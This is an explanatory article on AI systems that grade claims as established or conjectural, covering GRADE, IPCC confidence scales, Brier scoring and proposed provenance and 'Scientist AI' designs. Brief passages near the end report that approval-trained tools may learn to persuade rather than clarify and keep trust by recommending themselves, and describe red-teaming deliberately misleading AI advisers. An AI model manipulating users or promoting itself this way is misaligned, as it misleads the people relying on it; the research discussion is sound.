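# AI systems that track which claims are well established and which are conjecture

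## What it means for a claim to be established, and how confidence is scored

AI systems that track the standing of claims record the level of support for each statement they make or store. A claim is a single statement that can be true or false and that someone can check apart from the text around it. Its status is how well supported it is at a given date: established, supported, contested, conjectural or refuted. Ordinary large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, keep no such record. They compose text by predicting what comes next, and they often state a textbook result, a disputed finding and a guess in the same tone. Proposals to change this borrow from people who have long graded claims, such as mathematicians and medical reviewers, and from weather forecasting, which supplied the usual way of scoring stated probabilities.

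Suppose a parent is about to fly overseas with a child who is taking antibiotics, and asks a chatbot what to pack. The chatbot might answer, "Pack compression stockings for yourself, because they prevent silent clots in the deep veins of the leg. Bring a probiotic for your child, since it shortens the diarrhea that antibiotics cause. The stockings also save lives." All three claims are worded with the same confidence, but the evidence for them differs. *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024), a chapter of the handbook that medical reviewers at the Cochrane network follow, summarizes what studies have found on both products.

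| Claim in the answer | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Stockings prevent silent clots in the deep veins | 9 studies, 2,637 travelers; the risk falls by about 90% | Established |
| Probiotics shorten the diarrhea | 5 studies, 897 children; on average 0.6 days shorter, but results differ widely from study to study | Contested |
| Stockings save lives | 9 studies, 2,821 travelers; nobody died, with or without stockings | A guess |

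### Truth, support, consensus and confidence

Discussions of whether a claim is established often confuse whether it is true, how well supported it is, what specialists agree on, and how confident the system is. Consensus is the position that specialists in a field take on a claim after weighing all the evidence, and it can be mistaken. Confidence is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a system assigns to a claim being true. The four are usually correlated, which makes them hard to tell apart, but any two can conflict.

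Prime numbers provide a clear example of a false claim with strong support. Number theorists use a function called li(x) to estimate how many primes lie below a number x. The claim that this estimate never falls below the real count holds up to 10^19, but mathematicians have proved that it fails near 1.4 × 10^316. plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, a fact-checking page on a personal site, explains this result and cites the papers.

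Specialists can also share a mistaken expectation. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers) takes roughly n^ω arithmetic operations when n is very large, where ω is called the exponent of matrix multiplication. Many researchers expected ω to be 2, the lowest value possible. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that it is 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) sets this result against half a century of work on the question. The expectation was weaker than a considered consensus, and nobody had recorded ω = 2 as a theorem, but a system that graded claims by expert opinion would still have favored the wrong answer.

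For about a day, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that limits how far the count of primes can differ from its expected value, had decisive support but no consensus. The mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof on November 20, 2026. The evidence was public from then on, but specialists had not yet weighed it, and the community that maintains the proof-checking program Lean did not certify the proof until the next day.

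Suppose a language model whose training ended before that November gives the Riemann hypothesis 0.9. It will give the same score on November 19 and November 22, although the claim gained both a proof and the endorsement of experts in between. The same model might well give 0.8 to the claim that ω is 2, because it was trained on decades of papers in which researchers expected this, but the claim is false. The model's confidence can therefore differ from a claim's support, from expert consensus and from the truth, and a record that stores only one number per claim cannot show which of these has happened.

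### How people already grade claims

Mathematics has the simplest scheme. A statement with a proof is a theorem. A conjecture is a claim put forward without enough evidence or proof to settle it, and no number of checked cases turns one into a theorem, as the primes below 10^19 illustrate. A claimed proof isn't enough either. Maier (2026) writes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that claimed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong. On the day Alpöge released his claimed proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in the draft, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

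A claim's confidence grade depends on how the claim was checked. Alpöge worked with Anthropic's model Claude on his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. It consists of 17 million lines of code for Lean, which verifies every step mechanically. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) rests on four findings. Before the proof appeared, the formal statement of the hypothesis was already in Lean's shared library, Mathlib, and experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem the code proves is exactly the statement in Mathlib, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. The statements need comparing because it is easy to prove the wrong one. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* describes how a user can override Lean's definition of the natural numbers and then "prove" something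 that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem.

The label "theorem" applies only to a statement's exact wording. For example, OpenAI's written theorem on matrix multiplication allows algorithms that use division, but the Lean version does not. As Maier points out, this makes little difference to the exponent, but the formal check does not cover the exact constant in the manuscript. A statement can also be labeled a theorem without anyone understanding why it holds. Written versions of Alpöge's argument ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Torres observes that the checks do not explain it.

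Medicine can seldom prove anything in this sense, and it grades by degree. The most widely used scheme is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which more than 120 organizations endorse or use, according to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*. It has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Reviewers begin with the type of study. Randomized trials start at high, and observational studies usually start at low, because people who choose a treatment may differ from people who do not. Reviewers then lower the grade for any of five reasons:

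- flaws in how researchers ran the studies (risk of bias)
- unexplained disagreement between results (inconsistency)
- a mismatch between what the studies measured and what the reader wants to know (indirectness)
- too few people or events (imprecision)
- signs that researchers left unwelcome results unpublished (publication bias)

Each reason usually lowers the grade by one level, and a very severe problem lowers it by two. Reviewers can also raise the grade, mostly for observational studies, when the effect is large, when a larger dose produces a larger effect, or when the likely distortions would have hidden the effect instead of creating it.

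For clots in the surface veins, Schünemann and colleagues report that the risk with stockings is 0.45 times the risk without, but the 95% interval runs from 0.18 to 1.13, so a small increase is also possible. That imprecision lowers the certainty of the claim by one level, to moderate. For swelling of the legs, the average effect was large, at 4.7 points on a ten-point scale, but the studies used an unvalidated measure without blinding. Each of those two faults lowers the certainty by one level, so the claim ends at low. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* lists the standard phrasing reviewers use for each level: at high certainty a treatment "reduces" a risk, at moderate it "probably reduces" it, at low it "may reduce" it, and at very low the effects are "very uncertain". Under this convention, the chatbot would have told the parent in its second sentence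 that a probiotic may shorten the diarrhea.

The GRADE Working Group defines certainty of evidence as certainty that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a particular range, and its later guidance, *GRADE Certainty Ratings* (2025), still rates certainty against chosen thresholds and ranges. This matters for a machine that stores grades, because one body of evidence can give different grades to two claims that differ by a single number. For example, the interval for deep-vein clots runs from 0.04 to 0.26 times the usual risk, which strongly supports the claim that stockings cut the risk by at least half but gives much weaker support to the claim that they cut it by nine tenths. Grades also vary across the outcomes of one treatment. When reviewers need a single grade for all of them, they usually take the lowest among the outcomes critical to the decision, as BMJ Best Practice's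 *What is GRADE?* explains. A single confidence score for a whole chatbot answer would also hide differences in certainty between its claims.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses separate scales for confidence and likelihood. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, ask authors to judge the evidence for a finding (limited, medium or robust) and, separately, the agreement about it (low, medium or high). Authors use both judgments to assign one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Under the guidance, this confidence is a verbal judgment and must not be read as a probability, so it differs from an AI system's confidence score. The likelihood scale expresses probability. On it, "virtually certain" means 99–100%, "very likely" 90–100%,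 "likely" 66–100%, "about as likely as not" 33–66% and "unlikely" 0–33%, and two further terms cover rarer outcomes. Authors may state a likelihood for an outcome only when confidence in the underlying finding is high or very high.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also tell IPCC authors not to write "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. A language model might give 0.5 both to a fair coin landing heads and to a question nobody has studied. An IPCC author would say, with very high confidence, that the coin is about as likely as not to land heads. For the unstudied question, the author would report limited evidence and low agreement and give no likelihood. When the evidence for a finding is overwhelming, authors may state it as fact. Different author teams can assign different confidence levels given the same evidence and agreement. Each team must therefore write a "traceable account"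 of how it weighed the evidence, so that others can inspect its judgment.

### Why predicting text does not produce grades

All three schemes require someone to check a proof, look up how researchers ran a trial, or compare independent lines of evidence. Text prediction involves none of these steps. During training, developers adjust a language model so that it gives high probability to the words that come next in its training text. The resulting probabilities are for strings of words, not for claims. "Stockings reduce swelling" and "hosiery diminishes edema" make nearly the same claim, but the model will give one a much higher probability than the other. It also gives high probability to popular claims, whether they are true or false. If a thousand web pages in the training text repeat one small study, the model is trained on the finding a thousand times, whereas a GRADE reviewer would count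 one study.

A model can still contain some information about how well claims are supported. Medical reviews use "may" and "probably" in a regular way, and a model that predicts such reviews well has to learn some of that pattern. But the training objective rewards the right hedge only where the next word in a document is a hedge. It doesn't require the model to grade the support for a claim, and later stages of training can make matters worse by rewarding a guess over an admission of ignorance.

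### Scoring confidence

Anyone can score a system's confidence once the correct answers are known, whatever that confidence is based on. The two properties that matter are calibration and discrimination. A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often its claims are true, so that about 80% of the claims it gives 0.8 are true. It discriminates if it gives true claims higher confidence than false ones, whatever numbers it uses. The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit, runs a contest for programs that predict whether research findings will hold up in new data. The entries in the first round did neither. Claims with low scores and claims with high scores both replicated about half the time.

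The Brier score measures both properties at once. For N claims, with pᵢ the confidence in claim i and oᵢ equal to 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false,

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Always answering 0.5 scores 0.25. Some papers sum the squared errors over every possible answer, "false" as well as "true", which doubles the score for a yes/no claim, so scores from different papers are not directly comparable unless they use the same formula.

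The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by stating what it believes. Suppose a forecaster thinks a claim has probability q of being true but states p. Its expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q. Some other scores that sound just as reasonable lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between p and the outcome, a forecaster with q = 0.6 would expect a penalty of 0.48 by stating 0.6 but only 0.40 by stating 1, so it would do better by claiming to be certain.

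Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three terms, a result that *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) restates:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Computing them starts with grouping claims that have the same stated confidence. Calibration error is the squared gap between each group's confidence and its share of true claims, averaged over all claims. Resolution is the squared gap between each group's share of true claims and the overall share, averaged the same way. It grows as the groups differ more, so it is the part of the score that reflects discrimination. Uncertainty is the overall share of true claims multiplied by the share of false ones, so it depends only on the set of claims. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved that strictly proper scores in general split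 this way.

A Brier score is hard to interpret on its own because its uncertainty term depends on the share of claims in the test that are true. If 95% are true, a system that answers 0.95 to every claim scores 0.0475. Another system that scores 0.05 on the same test has done worse than one that uses only the average, although 0.05 would be an excellent score on a test where half the claims are true.

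Suppose a system states ten claims at 0.9 each, and six are true. The six true claims contribute 0.01 each and the four false ones 0.81 each, for a total of 3.30 and a score of 0.33. If the system had stated 0.6 for all ten, the true claims would have contributed 0.16 each and the false ones 0.36 each, for a score of 0.24. The difference of 0.09 is the calibration error, (0.9 − 0.6)². The remaining 0.24 is the uncertainty, 0.6 × 0.4. Resolution is zero in both cases because all ten claims are in one group. If the claims are independent and 0.9 is the right figure, six or fewer will be true only about once in eighty such sets, so it is reasonable to call the system overconfident. But if 0.7 is the right figure, six or fewer will be true about one time in three, so ten claims are too few to distinguish 0.6 from 0.7.

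The system that gives every claim 0.6 is perfectly calibrated on this set, but its scores don't help the reader decide which claims to doubt. Another system gives 0.8 to five of the claims, four of them true, and 0.4 to the other five, two of them true. It is just as well calibrated and scores 0.20, an improvement of 0.04 that comes from its resolution. A reader with time to check only five claims can check the ones at 0.4 and find three of the four errors, whereas with a flat 0.6 the reader can only pick at random.

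Poor calibration is the easier of the two faults to repair. A system that gave 0.6 to every true claim and 0.5 to every false one would be badly calibrated, but anyone who noticed the pattern could relabel the two numbers as 1 and 0 and get a perfect score. Relabeling cannot separate true claims from false ones if the system gave 0.6 to all of them.

A repair can also improve calibration but greatly reduce discrimination. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) reexamined a method for correcting the probabilities given by image classifiers. The method replaces each probability with the frequency observed among similar ones. Averaged over seven classifiers on a test with 100 categories, and with all figures multiplied by 100, it cut the calibration error from 0.039 to 0.003. But the discrimination term fell from 0.702 to 0.128, the Brier score rose from 0.327 to 0.865, and the share of images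 classified correctly dropped from 77.5% to 48.3%. Chirag Gupta and Aaditya Ramdas, who proposed this version of the method in 2022, had found it the best of those they compared, but they measured only calibration error.

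## Proposals for systems that record how well supported each claim is

Scoring confidence requires claims that someone has already separated and graded. Ordinary chatbots do not supply these, but several groups have designed systems that would. Much of this work goes back to *Truthful AI*, a 2021 paper by Owain Evans and colleagues, which proposed that AI systems be held to a standard of not stating falsehoods and that institutions judge whether they meet it. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Lukas Finnveden, who both co-wrote the paper, later wrote more detailed proposals at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. The engineer Eric Drexler and the Future of Life Foundation (FLF), a nonprofit that funds and starts new projects, have also published designs.

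| Design | What goes in | What it stores | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance tracing | Articles, papers, posts, AI answers | Single claims linked to their sources, with reliability scores | A tree of sources, or a one-screen summary |
| Rhetoric highlighting | The page someone is reading or writing, and the works it cites | Only the notes on that page | Marked passages with short explanations |
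| Large knowledge models | All public text | Meanings encoded as numbers, each annotated with sources | Answers from a language model that consults the store |
| Full epistemic stack | Sources on a disputed question | Who claimed what, and what supports or opposes it | Whatever an application builds on the record |

### Tracing a claim to its sources

The most ambitious of the five tools in Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) is provenance tracing. Provenance is the chain of sources, data and inferences from which a claim comes. Suppose a travel site writes that compression stockings prevent blood clots on long flights and cites a newspaper, which had reported on the Cochrane review of nine trials. The system would handle the claim in five layers:

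1. A language model splits the travel article into single claims. It tags each with its context, whether the article is the first to make it or repeats it, and whether it is a matter of fact or opinion.
2. The system follows the citations from the travel site to the newspaper, the review and the trials. Where a writer gives no source, it infers the likely ones and attaches a probability to each link.
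3. It calculates a reliability score from the quality of the sources at each level. It adjusts for conflicts of interest and looks for pages that cite each other in a circle.
4. A public database keeps the results and their earlier versions. Anyone can endorse or dispute a single link, for example by objecting that the newspaper misreported the review.
5. An interface shows the chain to readers and makes it available to other software.

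The system has to compare the wording at both ends of every link, because claims change as people repeat them. The trials found fewer silent clots, which show up on a scan but which the traveler never notices. If the newspaper shortened this to "clots" and the travel site changed it to "saves lives", every citation would still lead back to nine trials in which nobody died. The system will sometimes get these comparisons wrong. Forethought sees no obvious technical barrier to building it but warns that errors could accumulate when language models work on the output of other language models. If a model judges each link correctly 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets all five links of a chain right only 77% of the time. With 99% accuracy per link, that rises to 95%.

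AI answers can be sources too. In retrieval-augmented generation, a chatbot looks up documents before it answers, so the system can trace the answer to those documents. Forethought would treat an AI answer without sources as weak evidence, which would give developers a reason to make answers traceable.

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a proposal from Google, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) recommend that an AI agent explain, on request, which tools it used, how it vetted its sources, how it weighed conflicting evidence and under what conditions its conclusion would no longer hold. They also point out that the reasoning a model writes out today can be a plausible justification for an answer it had already reached. An audit trail that a model writes about itself therefore needs checking like any other claim. They also suggest visual markers to distinguish statements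 based on peer-reviewed consensus from those pieced together from blogs.

The reliability scores could come partly from another system Forethought sketches, which would track people and organizations. It would collect a public figure's past statements and check factual claims against primary sources, predictions against events, and promises against what the person did. Forethought suggests scoring a vague statement by averaging over its plausible readings. Scores would vary by topic, because someone can be reliable on one subject and overpromise on another.

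### Flagging weak claims on the page

Rhetoric highlighting software, which needs no public database, identifies the stated and implied claims in a text, fetches the relevant passages from the works it cites, and runs classifiers for faults such as misused citations, selective quotation and loaded language. It then estimates how serious each fault is and picks the ones worth showing. Readers see these faults underlined or highlighted in color, can hover over them for a one-line explanation, and can hide whole categories. Authors could run the same checks on a draft. A simpler version is a button that checks whether a cited paper says what the text claims and shows the two passages side by side. For the travel article, it would show "saves lives" next to the review's count of zero deaths.

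These flags record faults rather than support, so a reader cannot tell whether an unflagged sentence rests on good evidence or has problems the classifiers missed.

Forethought estimated the cost of highlighting everything a person reads in an hour. At two minutes a page and 20 sentences a page, the person reads 600 sentences. With five calls to a language model per sentence and 1,000 tokens per call, highlighting them takes 3 million tokens. AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. At December 2025 prices, Forethought estimated that the hour would cost at least $1, and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars.

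The cost in dollars is three times the price of a million tokens, so readers can update it as prices change. Forethought's $1 corresponds to a price of about $0.33 per million. Its separate estimate for writing notes on social media posts, $0.01 to $0.10 per 1,000 tokens from a high-quality model, corresponds to $10 to $100 per million, or $30 to $300 for the hour of reading. A cheaper model can still cost as much if it uses more tokens per call. Making a single call per sentence would cut the cost to a fifth. Forethought calls its allowance of tokens "probably excessive".

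Sharing annotations among readers saves more money than any likely cut in token prices. Annotating a ten-page document takes 1 million tokens, which costs $10 at $10 per million. That is expensive for one reader, but only a tenth of a cent each for 10,000 readers. This favors designs that store their findings over designs that analyze every page again for each reader.

### Testing the models that do the checking

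Forethought also proposes public tests of what it calls epistemic virtue, meaning habits such as calibration, clarity and resistance to flattery. In some, called flip tests, a tester changes only which company or ideology a position belongs to and checks whether the model's verdict changes. Others score the model's stated probabilities with proper scoring rules.

The test closest to claim tracking checks a "pedantic mode", in which a model must avoid statements that are even ambiguously false. The tester extracts every claim that a careful reader could attribute to an answer and scores each against sources. "Stockings save lives" would fail. "Stockings prevent clots" might also fail, because a reader could take it to include clots that cause symptoms, and the silent-clot result is only indirect evidence about those.

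A model could pass this test by saying almost nothing, so Forethought's suite also rewards thoroughness and penalizes hedges that obscure what the model is claiming. Its methods would change from time to time so that developers cannot train a model to score well on fixed measures without making it more honest. The results help people choose a model, but even one with an excellent average score can be wrong about a particular claim.

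### Keeping knowledge outside the language model

A language model stores what it has learned in billions of numerical weights, and nobody can attach a citation to a single fact stored that way. Drexler proposes a separate store in his essay *Large Knowledge Models* (updated July 2025). AI systems would read all public text and translate it into embeddings, which are lists of a thousand or more numbers that place similar meanings close together. Each item would be a separate object with its sources attached, so operators could add, correct or delete it without retraining a model. Language models would consult the store when they answer questions.

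Drexler's store would also improve between questions. AI systems would compare its contents, filter out noise and add inferences that readers can trace to their sources. Provenance, consensus and especially consilience (agreement among independent lines of evidence) would guide this work. To see why independence matters, suppose three findings are each three times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. If they are independent, they raise even odds to 27 to 1, a probability of 96%, but if all three come from the same dataset, they count as one finding and the probability is 75%.

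Language models from different companies and countries agree on most factual questions. Drexler attributes this to the models having absorbed information from many sources about the same world, and he expects separate knowledge models to converge similarly. But language models were also trained on many of the same documents. If several of them agreed that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 2, their agreement would add almost no evidence. A store that uses consilience to assess claims has to count the independent sources behind the models.

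Drexler wants the store to represent what people claim to know, along with the evidence and controversies, rather than declare what is true. He expects that "impartial representation bends toward truth" because accurate accounts of the world have far more evidence behind them, and he gives the example of the detailed science of measuring the Earth's shape compared with flat-earth theories. He also expects several competing stores, which would prevent a single point of failure.

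Embeddings may be a poor fit for grading claims. Drexler prefers them because they can express nuance and ambiguity that words lose, but two sentences that differ only in a number tend to have similar embeddings. A system that merges similar items could therefore combine claims that deserve different grades, such as claims that stockings cut the risk by different amounts. The store would also need to keep each claim's exact wording, if only so that people can check it.

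GPTKB, a system from TU Dresden, repeatedly questions OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 and organizes the answers into triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object. According to TU Dresden's *Best demo award for GPTKB at ISWC*, it holds 101 million triples about more than 2.9 million entities. Researchers can search it for errors, biases and contradictions in the model's knowledge. But GPT-4.1 is the only source for each triple, so GPTKB records the model's answers without evidence for them. Scientist AI, a design by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, starts earlier, with the training data, where it separates what people wrote from what is true.

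### Separating the record from the verdict

Oliver Sourbut and Ben Goldhaber developed the "full epistemic stack" while both worked at FLF. It has layers for gathering, structuring and assessing evidence, and *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs* (Sourbut and Jacobson, 2026) lists tasks for each. The gathering layer extracts claims, records who made them, when and in what context, and matches claims that different sources word differently. The structuring layer records which claims people offer in support of others, which question each side is answering, and how the argument changes over time. The assessment layer checks for double-counted evidence, missing sources, and rhetoric that makes claims seem better supported than they are. It also identifies cruxes, the disagreements that would most change the overall picture if resolved.

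Sourbut and Goldhaber would let each application assess how well supported a claim is. People who reject one another's assessments could still share a record of who claimed what and on what grounds. Forethought's provenance tracing, by contrast, calculates reliability scores within the shared system.

The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 illustrates the advantage of keeping the two apart. In 2024 Saar Wilf, the founder of the analysis company Rootclaim, and Peter Miller held a $100,000 debate on it that ran for more than 15 hours. Both judges decided that the virus had come from animals. Sourbut and Jacobson report that six independent probability analyses of the same evidence differed by 23 orders of magnitude. Two analysts would differ by about this much if they disagreed by a factor of 200, always in the same direction, on each of ten pieces of evidence. A system that published only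 an average would hide these disagreements. A record of the structure could show which pieces of evidence the analysts weighed differently, although it could not determine who was right.

### Who judges the judges?

All of these designs use AI systems to decide whether evidence supports a claim. Each decision is itself a claim that someone or something has to assess. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* describes this as a regress and asks how to make the subtle errors of early systems shrink instead of compounding.

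Repeated checking can make a record's labels more accurate or less accurate. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong. A checker that corrects 80% of the wrong labels and wrongly changes 2% of the correct ones cuts the error rate to 5.6% in one pass and toward 2.4% with further passes. A checker that corrects 30% and wrongly changes 10% raises the error rate with each pass, toward 25%. These figures assume that the checker is as likely to catch an error it has missed before as a new one. If it uses the same language model as the system it checks, it may miss the same errors on every pass.

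Measuring those rates requires claims with known answers, called ground truth. Forecasts provide ground truth once the events happen, but other questions lack it. Forethought gives the example of conceptual research, where people find it hard to tell whether an explanation clarifies the subject or is merely satisfying. If developers train a system on human approval, it may learn to persuade people rather than clarify the subject. People might not notice, and a tool that gained their trust early could keep it by recommending itself over its rivals.

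Forethought offers partial answers but concedes that it has no clear picture of what a full solution would look like. Developers could collect expert judgments now, since this takes human time that more computing power cannot replace. They could also design training in which AI systems improve by working against one another, if there is reason to think this rewards truth. Researchers could study how existing tools fail, and builders could keep audit trails that outsiders can inspect when two tools disagree. Marchal and colleagues suggest that a third AI agent might settle such disputes and log its own reasoning. The third agent would itself need checking, but people could examine its log.

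In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Finnveden proposes learning which kinds of reasoning work on questions with known outcomes and applying those lessons to questions without them. In forecasting, for example, questions about tomorrow's news provide enough data to train on directly. For questions that take one to twelve months to resolve, developers can tell AI systems to reason in different ways and see which way predicts best. Beyond a year, Finnveden expects too few outcomes to train on, so people would have to judge the forecasts using what worked at shorter range. They would therefore need lessons they can understand, such as a finding that arguments from analogy usually do badly, rather than a 100,000-word prompt that happens to give good results.

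Researchers could test a model's predictions over a longer period by training it only on text from before a certain date and asking it about what came later. For example, a model trained only on text written up to 1990 could grade how well supported that year's scientific claims were, and researchers could compare its grades with later findings. Keeping later information out of the training text is difficult, partly because web pages change after publication.

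Finnveden also proposes having a red team, a group that plays the attacker, make AI advisers as subtly misleading as possible to see whether people notice. If people make terrible forecasts as a result, developers should assume that a deceptive AI could fool people too. A good result is less informative, because a more capable system might find tricks that the red team did not. He also supports scalable oversight, in which AI helps people check work they could not judge alone, for example by breaking an argument into steps and examining a sample of them.

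The main uncertainty is how far lessons from resolved questions apply to other questions. A preference for independent sources probably helps in history as well as in medicine. It is much less clear which resolved questions would teach anyone to judge whether a digital mind is conscious. Forethought gives this as a case where an error could have enormous consequences. On such questions a system can still record the arguments and who holds them, but nobody can check whether the claims it rates at 0.8 are true 80% of the time.

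### What people have built

Several parts of these designs exist, mostly as prototypes. The most widely used resembles rhetoric highlighting. Users of the social network X can attach notes to misleading posts, and the first bot-written notes appeared in the second half of 2025. According to Forethought, X publishes a note if enough readers across the political spectrum find it helpful. This gives the bots a clear target, although helpfulness to readers is only a rough substitute for truth.

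In early 2025 Elicit, which makes AI tools for researchers, and the funding platform Manifund held a hackathon with about 40 participants. Three of the nine projects shared a $10,000 prize. One winner, by Campbell Hutcheson, highlights passages in online posts that readers dispute in the comments. Another, by Panda Smith and Charlie George, uses language models to search scientific papers for errors serious enough to justify retraction. They tried it on 100 papers. A user later ran the tool on a paper dated December 2024, and it mistook that date for one in the future. The tool found little else wrong but gave the paper a 90% retraction score, and 85% on a second run.

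FLF then funded longer projects through its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, which offered stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 for twelve weeks of work on pilot tools, from July to October 2025. In February 2026, Cotton-Barratt, Lizka and Sourbut encouraged others to start building from Forethought's sketches in *Some tools for collective epistemics*.

The main thing still missing is a shared public record. In June 2026 Sourbut and Jacobson wrote that existing AI tools, such as research assistants and personal wikis, mostly produce notes for one investigator that others cannot easily combine or defend against hostile scrutiny. FLF set aside about $200,000 in prizes for methods that build reusable records, with entries due by July 19. The test cases were the origin of COVID-19, whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole, and whether eggs are healthy. They range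 from a bitter dispute to a question physicists consider settled, so a method that treats everything as controversial should do badly.

FLF's *Judging Criteria* require entries to be "meaningfully better" than what a standard AI research tool produces on the same question. Judges also consider whether an entry preserves uncertainty, shows which evidence drives the conclusion and gives other teams something to extend. They can tell whether an entry makes the egg question easier to think about, but none of the seven criteria measures an error rate, so a high mark would not show how many of the entry's claims about eggs are true.

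## Keeping reports, facts and conjectures apart in a model's data

Most of the tools described so far examine text after a person or a language model has written it. Another approach changes the text that a model learns from. Even when a sentence is false, it is true that somebody wrote it. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives the example of Ptolemy, who wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth. His claim is false, but the fact that he wrote it will stay true whatever astronomers discover.

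If p stands for any claim and A for any source, then "A said that p" and p are separate claims, and either can be true when the other is false. "Ptolemy said that the Sun orbits the Earth" accurately reports a false claim. An invented quotation from a physicist can still contain correct physics. A system that stores "A said that p" can keep the report as evidence and estimate the probability of p separately, whereas a system that stores only p has to accept it or throw it out.

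The Scientist AI is a plan for training a model on data of this kind. It comes from LawZero, a Montreal organization that Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) first proposed it, without equations, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe its central component, the Predictor, mathematically in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The researchers' main concern is safety. People write to persuade, sell and reassure, and a model that learns to continue their text may pick up these aims along with the facts.

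### How the Scientist AI would handle a claim

A program first rewrites every source in the training data as records of two kinds. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation that someone has run, or a proven statement. Almost everything else becomes a communication act, which records that a named source said something at a given place and time. For example, the travel site's sentence "Stockings save lives" would become something like "The travel site stated on May 3, 2026: 'Stockings save lives.'"

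The same step turns sentences that are neither true nor false, such as "Hello!", into claims, such as "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'". The program can store a moral judgment in this form too, without deciding whether moral judgments can be true.

Bengio and colleagues use the term "factual syntax" for a claim written with no speaker attached. The term can mislead because they also write hypotheses this way. For example, "Stockings save lives" in factual syntax is a variable that is either true or false, and the system has to estimate its probability. The system takes such a claim as given only if the dataset also includes it as an observation.

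The Predictor is a neural network that takes a question y and a context x and returns a probability, Q(y | x). Its developers would train it toward the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that follows from a starting assumption and the data:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here Dₙ is the set of n rewritten records, and P₀ is the prior (the probability before any evidence), which would favor explanations with short descriptions. Nobody can calculate this posterior exactly for so many statements. The design therefore requires a training objective that reaches zero only when all the Predictor's answers match the posterior. Training must never reward an answer for its effects, such as pleasing the user. The network also starts from random values, not from an existing language model.

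A second model, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements that might account for a record, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is. For the travel site's sentence, the Explainer might propose "Stockings save lives", "The writer confused silent clots with fatal ones" and "The site earns money from selling stockings". The first is required, because whenever a source asserts a claim, the Explainer must include the claim itself among the possible explanations. Outside mathematics and raw data, nearly all text consists of communication acts, so without this rule the Predictor would get little training in judging plain claims.

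Intermediate statements can also help estimate the probability that a mathematical conjecture is true. Suppose the Explainer generates a proof sketch and the Predictor assigns a 0.7 probability to the sketch being sound. If the conjecture has probability 0.99 when the sketch is sound and 0.3 when it is not, its overall probability is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.78. The system can show the reader the sketch along with this estimate.

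Ordinary software then withholds any answer that would raise the risk of a specified harm too much. Designers can also set thresholds so that the system answers "true" near 1, "false" near 0 and "unknown" in between.

A user could ask this system how likely it is that stockings save lives, and how likely a travel site is to say they do. The first probability might be low and the second close to 1. Training a model to continue text mostly teaches it to estimate the second.

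### Three reports of one finding

Storing the source of each claim matters most when several sources repeat one another. Suppose a claim starts with a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. A laboratory tests it and reports a positive result. The probability of such a report is 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, so the report multiplies the odds by 4, raising them to 1 to 1, a probability of 50%.

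Two more articles then report the same finding. If each describes a separate test by an equally reliable laboratory, each multiplies the odds by 4 again, raising them to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. But if both authors copied the first report, they would have repeated it whether the claim was true or false, so the probability stays at 50%.

Often the system cannot tell whether both articles are copies or both describe new tests. Suppose it gives each possibility a 50% chance. If the claim is true, the probability of getting two more positive reports is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8², or 0.82. If the claim is false, it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2², or 0.52. Together the two articles multiply the odds by 0.82/0.52, about 1.6, so the probability of the claim rises from 50% to 61%. The agreement also raises the probability that the articles are copies from 50% to 75%, because copies always agree with the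 original and separate tests sometimes do not.

Repetition can sometimes be evidence for a claim. If later authors checked the work and were half as likely to repeat a false finding as a true one, each repetition would double the odds that the finding is true, and two would raise its probability from 50% to 80%.

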